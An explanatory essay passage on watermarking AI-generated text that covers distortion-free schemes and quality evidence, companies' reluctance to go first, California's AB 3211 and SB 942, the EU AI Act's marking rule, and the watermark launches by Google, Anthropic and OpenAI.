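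I think Aaronson and Mowshowitz are right about distortion-free watermarks. Gruber's objection applies to the "green" and "red" scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, but a distortion-free watermark moves the choice towards the better word as often as away from it. Always getting the model's most likely word would mean switching off random sampling, and a commenter on Aaronson's blog pointed out that people generally think this makes the writing worse. In a follow-up quoted by the same commenter, Gruber conceded that a watermark might leave quality unchanged but called that "highly unlikely".

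The available tests support Aaronson. Google DeepMind compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without its watermark, SynthID-Text. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, neither of which was statistically significant. Gruber objected that nobody gives a thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been slightly better. His criticism of the measure is fair, but Anthropic also cites a controlled study in which people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality.

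OpenAI found no practically meaningful loss when it ran its Astra model on several standard benchmarks with textGrain on, according to 樊. Benchmarks usually grade whether an answer is correct, so this result is weaker evidence about prose quality than the side-by-side comparison.

The main drawback of Aaronson's scheme in its basic form is that it gives the same answer each time someone asks the same question. This hurts programmers who have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt, because every attempt is identical.

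textGrain reduces this cost but can't eliminate it. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free watermark can give the detector more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. If OpenAI wants a stronger signal from the same text, it has to accept more repetition. Mistral spreads the cost differently, by choosing at random from several hidden sets of keys for each request, so that repeated prompts can produce different answers. OpenAI's August 2024 statement didn't mention the loss of variety.

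## Competitors that do not watermark, and laws that would bind them

A watermark can drive away customers even if it doesn't make ChatGPT's writing worse, because some people don't want anyone to find out that they used ChatGPT. Aaronson says the fear of losing these customers was the main reason OpenAI's leaders held the watermark back. The leaders expected them to switch to a chatbot without a watermark, so a rule requiring every company to watermark might have solved the problem.

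### Why no company wants to go first

Suppose OpenAI and a rival have 100 customers each. If only one of them adds a watermark, ten of its customers switch to the other. The watermark also benefits the company that adds it, perhaps through a better reputation or contracts with schools, and this benefit is worth as much as four customers.

| | Rival adds a watermark | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
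| OpenAI adds a watermark | OpenAI 104, rival 104 | OpenAI 94, rival 110 |
| OpenAI doesn't | OpenAI 110, rival 94 | OpenAI 100, rival 100 |

OpenAI does better without a watermark whether the rival watermarks (110 versus 104) or not (100 versus 94). The rival is in the same position, so neither adds a watermark and both end up with 100, although both would prefer the 104 they would get if both watermarked. A law requiring both companies to watermark would solve this collective-action problem.

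This result depends on invented numbers. If the watermark were worth more than ten customers, each company would add it without a law. If rivals copied the market leader, as the teacher on Daily Nous expected, OpenAI would lose customers only temporarily. A law also can't bring back people who would rather use no chatbot than one with a watermark.

Teachers would also gain from a common rule, because each company's detector recognises only that company's text. If ChatGPT wrote half of a school's AI-written essays and OpenAI's detector caught 90% of those, the school would catch 45% of all its AI-written essays. With watermarks and equally good detectors for every chatbot, it would catch 90%. But the school would have to run several detectors. Five detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together flag nearly 5% of honest essays, so each would need a stricter threshold.

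In the White House commitments of July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had already agreed on common rules for other media, but not for text. In May 2024 OpenAI wrote that making content authenticity work in practice "will require collective action", but the example it gave was platforms preserving metadata.

### California's AB 3211

The California legislature was already considering a bill that could have forced every company to watermark text. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, a Democrat, introduced AB 3211 in February 2024. According to the bill's versions in CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024), it began as a placeholder that made minor changes to a privacy law, and Wicks turned it into a watermarking bill in March. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, sponsored it.

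The June version required any company offering a generative AI system to put an "imperceptible and maximally indelible watermark" into the system's output. It defined that output to include text, and its definition of a watermark also mentioned computer code. Companies would have had to give the public a free decoder. The bill's findings listed academic dishonesty among the harms of unlabelled AI content. If this version had become law, OpenAI would have had to watermark ChatGPT's text from July 2026, and its competitors in California would have had to watermark theirs.

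Industry groups objected to the text requirement in particular. TechNet, NetChoice and their allies told legislators that "there isn't a program that can watermark text" and asked them to remove the requirement, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024). They were wrong, since the same analysis reported that Google had announced a text watermark the month before. OpenAI's had also been ready for about a year, although the public didn't know that yet.

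Other objections were stronger. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* pointed out that the bill covered even a graduate student's small model for predicting DNA sequences. The article also argued that someone could strip the watermark from a fake and upload it as authentic, so the law might help deceivers while burdening honest users. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wanted the bill to focus on especially troublesome content.

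On 22 and 23 August 2024, amendments in the Senate narrowed the bill. The final text, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), differed from the June version in several ways that matter here:

| | Late June 2024 | 23 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Content named | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| AI companies covered | All that offer generative AI | Those whose systems can make realistic false depictions of people, places or events |
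| Detection tool | Free to the public | Public, but the company may limit access to protect its method |
| Websites hosting AI models | May not offer a system that doesn't watermark | May not offer a system that gives its maker no way to mark content |
| Highest penalty per violation | $500,000 | $100,000 |

The final bill also required camera and recorder makers to offer a way to mark authentic recordings, and required large online platforms to label content with its origin or as having "unknown provenance".

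### Which version OpenAI supported

Reuters reported OpenAI's support for the California bill on 26 August, about three weeks after the company had defended withholding its text watermark. According to *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (Tong, 2024), OpenAI wrote to Wicks that transparency and provenance requirements such as watermarking were important, especially in an election year. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that new technology and standards could help people "avoid confusion between human-generated and photorealistic AI-generated content".

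The two positions look inconsistent only if the bill still covered text when OpenAI supported it. The Senate Judiciary Committee did not list OpenAI as a supporter in June, but the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024) did, in a list verified on 25 August, two days after the last amendment. Kwon's word "photorealistic" also appears in the bill's findings, where the amendment of 22 August added it. This suggests that OpenAI supported the version that did not cover text.

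That version was slightly ambiguous because it defined synthetic content as "information, including images, videos, and audio", and "including" could leave room for other kinds. OpenAI would probably have been covered because ChatGPT also makes images, so a regulator might have argued that its text needed marking too. But legislators had deleted "text" from the definitions and academic dishonesty from the findings, which would have made that argument hard to win.

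So OpenAI could support AB 3211 and withhold its text watermark without contradicting itself. But its support doesn't show that it wanted a common rule for text. If OpenAI had worried only about rivals that didn't watermark, the June version would have addressed most of that concern, yet OpenAI wasn't on the June list of supporters. This is only weak evidence about its motives, because that version would have imposed other burdens, such as requiring chatbots to get each user's consent before a conversation began and companies to produce audited risk reports every year.

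The technology companies Adobe, Digimarc and Steg.AI also joined the supporters between June and late August. Digimarc and Steg.AI sell watermarking technology and stood to gain business from a mandate. The Service Employees International Union's California branch and the Center for Countering Digital Hate had supported the bill since at least June.

The industry groups still opposed the bill after the amendments. In their letter of 26 August, TechNet (2024) and three other associations no longer mentioned text. They said platforms couldn't reliably label everything their users posted, and that sending full security test reports to the state could help attackers. They also preferred a federal standard, and warned that people might start to ignore labels if every picture had one.

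The Assembly had passed AB 3211 by 62 votes to 0 in May, when it still covered text. The bill died without a Senate vote. On 31 August, the last day of the session, the Senate moved it to the inactive file at Senator Gonzalez's request.

In September, California's governor signed a narrower law, Senator Josh Becker's SB 942. It requires AI companies to offer free detection tools and disclose that content is AI-generated, according to CCIA, one of the associations that had opposed AB 3211. The law covers images, video and audio but not text, so OpenAI could obey it without releasing the text watermark.

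### Google went first without a law

Google announced its text watermark in May 2024, three months before OpenAI publicly defended withholding its own. Google later built it into Gemini's production systems and published code that lets others use it, as InfoQ (2026) reports. At least one large competitor was therefore willing to watermark text without a law requiring it.

Google's example is only a partial test of OpenAI's fear, though, because Google restricted access to its detector. Few teachers or employers could check whether Gemini had written something, so a student who wanted to avoid being caught had little reason to leave Gemini. OpenAI could have released its watermark with the same restriction, but that would have done little for the teachers who wanted a detector.

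### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act includes the common rule for text that California had dropped. Article 50(2) requires generative AI providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way so that others can detect it. The obligation began on 2 August 2026, with a transition until December for systems already on the market.

The Act doesn't require companies to use a watermark. Its introductory text, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, also lists metadata, fingerprints and logging, and it requires methods to be reliable and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". Aaronson rejected logging on privacy grounds.

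According to the introductory text, the obligation also shouldn't cover systems that mainly help with standard editing. ChatGPT does much more than that, so the exception probably doesn't apply to it. A non-native speaker who polishes an essay with a dedicated grammar checker may therefore get unmarked text, while one who asks ChatGPT to rewrite it gets watermarked text. This is close to the unequal treatment OpenAI warned about in 2024.

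A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, explains in more detail how companies can comply. OpenAI backed the code in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) and said provenance methods "should be built collectively and work across the ecosystem". It also wanted the code to stay flexible enough to reflect the limits of current techniques. About 190 organisations signed the code, according to Anthropic, which signed in July along with several other major AI companies.

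Anthropic announced its watermark in August. It applies worldwide to new Claude models launched in the EU after 2 August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic applied it worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region, and it is adding the watermark to older models during the transition. Its detector is in private preview, but Anthropic says those who can apply for access include educational organisations, regulators, journalists and independent researchers.

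OpenAI announced its textGrain watermark on 5 October, two months after the European obligation began. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the purpose was to comply with the EU's rules. The watermark covers text from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only in the EU. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) explains that developers anywhere who use OpenAI's API can turn the watermark on, but it is off by default. OpenAI is giving the detector to approved researchers first.

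Rijo reported that the ChatGPT and Codex watermarks would arrive in the EU within weeks. A column by the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) still described their status as "EU-first, rolling out" on 6 November.

### Did customers leave?

In the EU, the law has removed much of the disadvantage that OpenAI feared, since its main competitors have the same obligation. Outside the EU, OpenAI could now gain customers from Anthropic in the way it once feared losing them to others, because Claude's new models watermark their text everywhere and ChatGPT doesn't do so for users in the US.

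This doesn't prove that OpenAI limited textGrain to the EU for commercial reasons. OpenAI said it wanted to learn from a small launch, and a company that doubts the benefits of a watermark has good reason to do only what the law requires. But fear of losing users to Google or Anthropic is a weaker excuse for withholding a watermark outside the EU now that both companies watermark their own text.

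There is still little evidence on how customers react to watermarks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published figures on people who left because of one. Analysts at the research firm Gartner expect the new transparency rules to increase workers' use of AI tools that their employers haven't approved, according to Information Age. Their forecast concerns workers who want to hide their use of AI, not customers in general.

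The different launches make a better test possible. If customers in the United States leave Claude for ChatGPT after Anthropic adds its watermark, that would be evidence that watermarking loses customers when a rival doesn't do it. If people in the EU use ChatGPT less while usage elsewhere holds steady, that would suggest some people dislike watermarks even when every major chatbot has one. In its 2023 survey, OpenAI asked only about the first situation. The companies would still have to separate the effect of a watermark from those of new models and prices, and customers would have to know about the watermark.

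### Models that people run themselves

Even a worldwide law would be hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The watermark is added by the software that picks each token, which is separate from the model's parameters. OpenAI controls both for ChatGPT, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can use ordinary sampling software and get text with no watermark. Google has published watermarking code, but people who run their own models can choose whether to use it.

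The June version of California's AB 3211 required companies that released downloadable models to test whether users could disable the watermark, and it barred websites from hosting models that didn't watermark. Those rules might have kept some of these models off large, well-known sites, but they couldn't have controlled what people did with models they had already downloaded. The August version required only that a hosted system let its maker mark content.

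The European law covers some of these cases. Its introductory text says companies can mark content at the model level, which would help businesses that build on the model comply. A website selling an open-weight model's essays in the EU would have to mark them, even though it didn't make the model. Regulators would have to find that website first, and a student running the same model at home could leave out the watermark.

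Whether competitors watermark also affects how easily people can remove a watermark from ChatGPT's text. In 2024 OpenAI pointed out that a user could have another model reword the text to remove it. This works less well if every company watermarks, because the second model adds its own watermark. Anthropic says Claude's translations carry one too, since Claude chooses every word. A student who rewords a ChatGPT essay with Claude would only replace OpenAI's watermark with Anthropic's, which a school with both detectors could still find. With an open-weight model, the student could remove ChatGPT's watermark without adding a new one.
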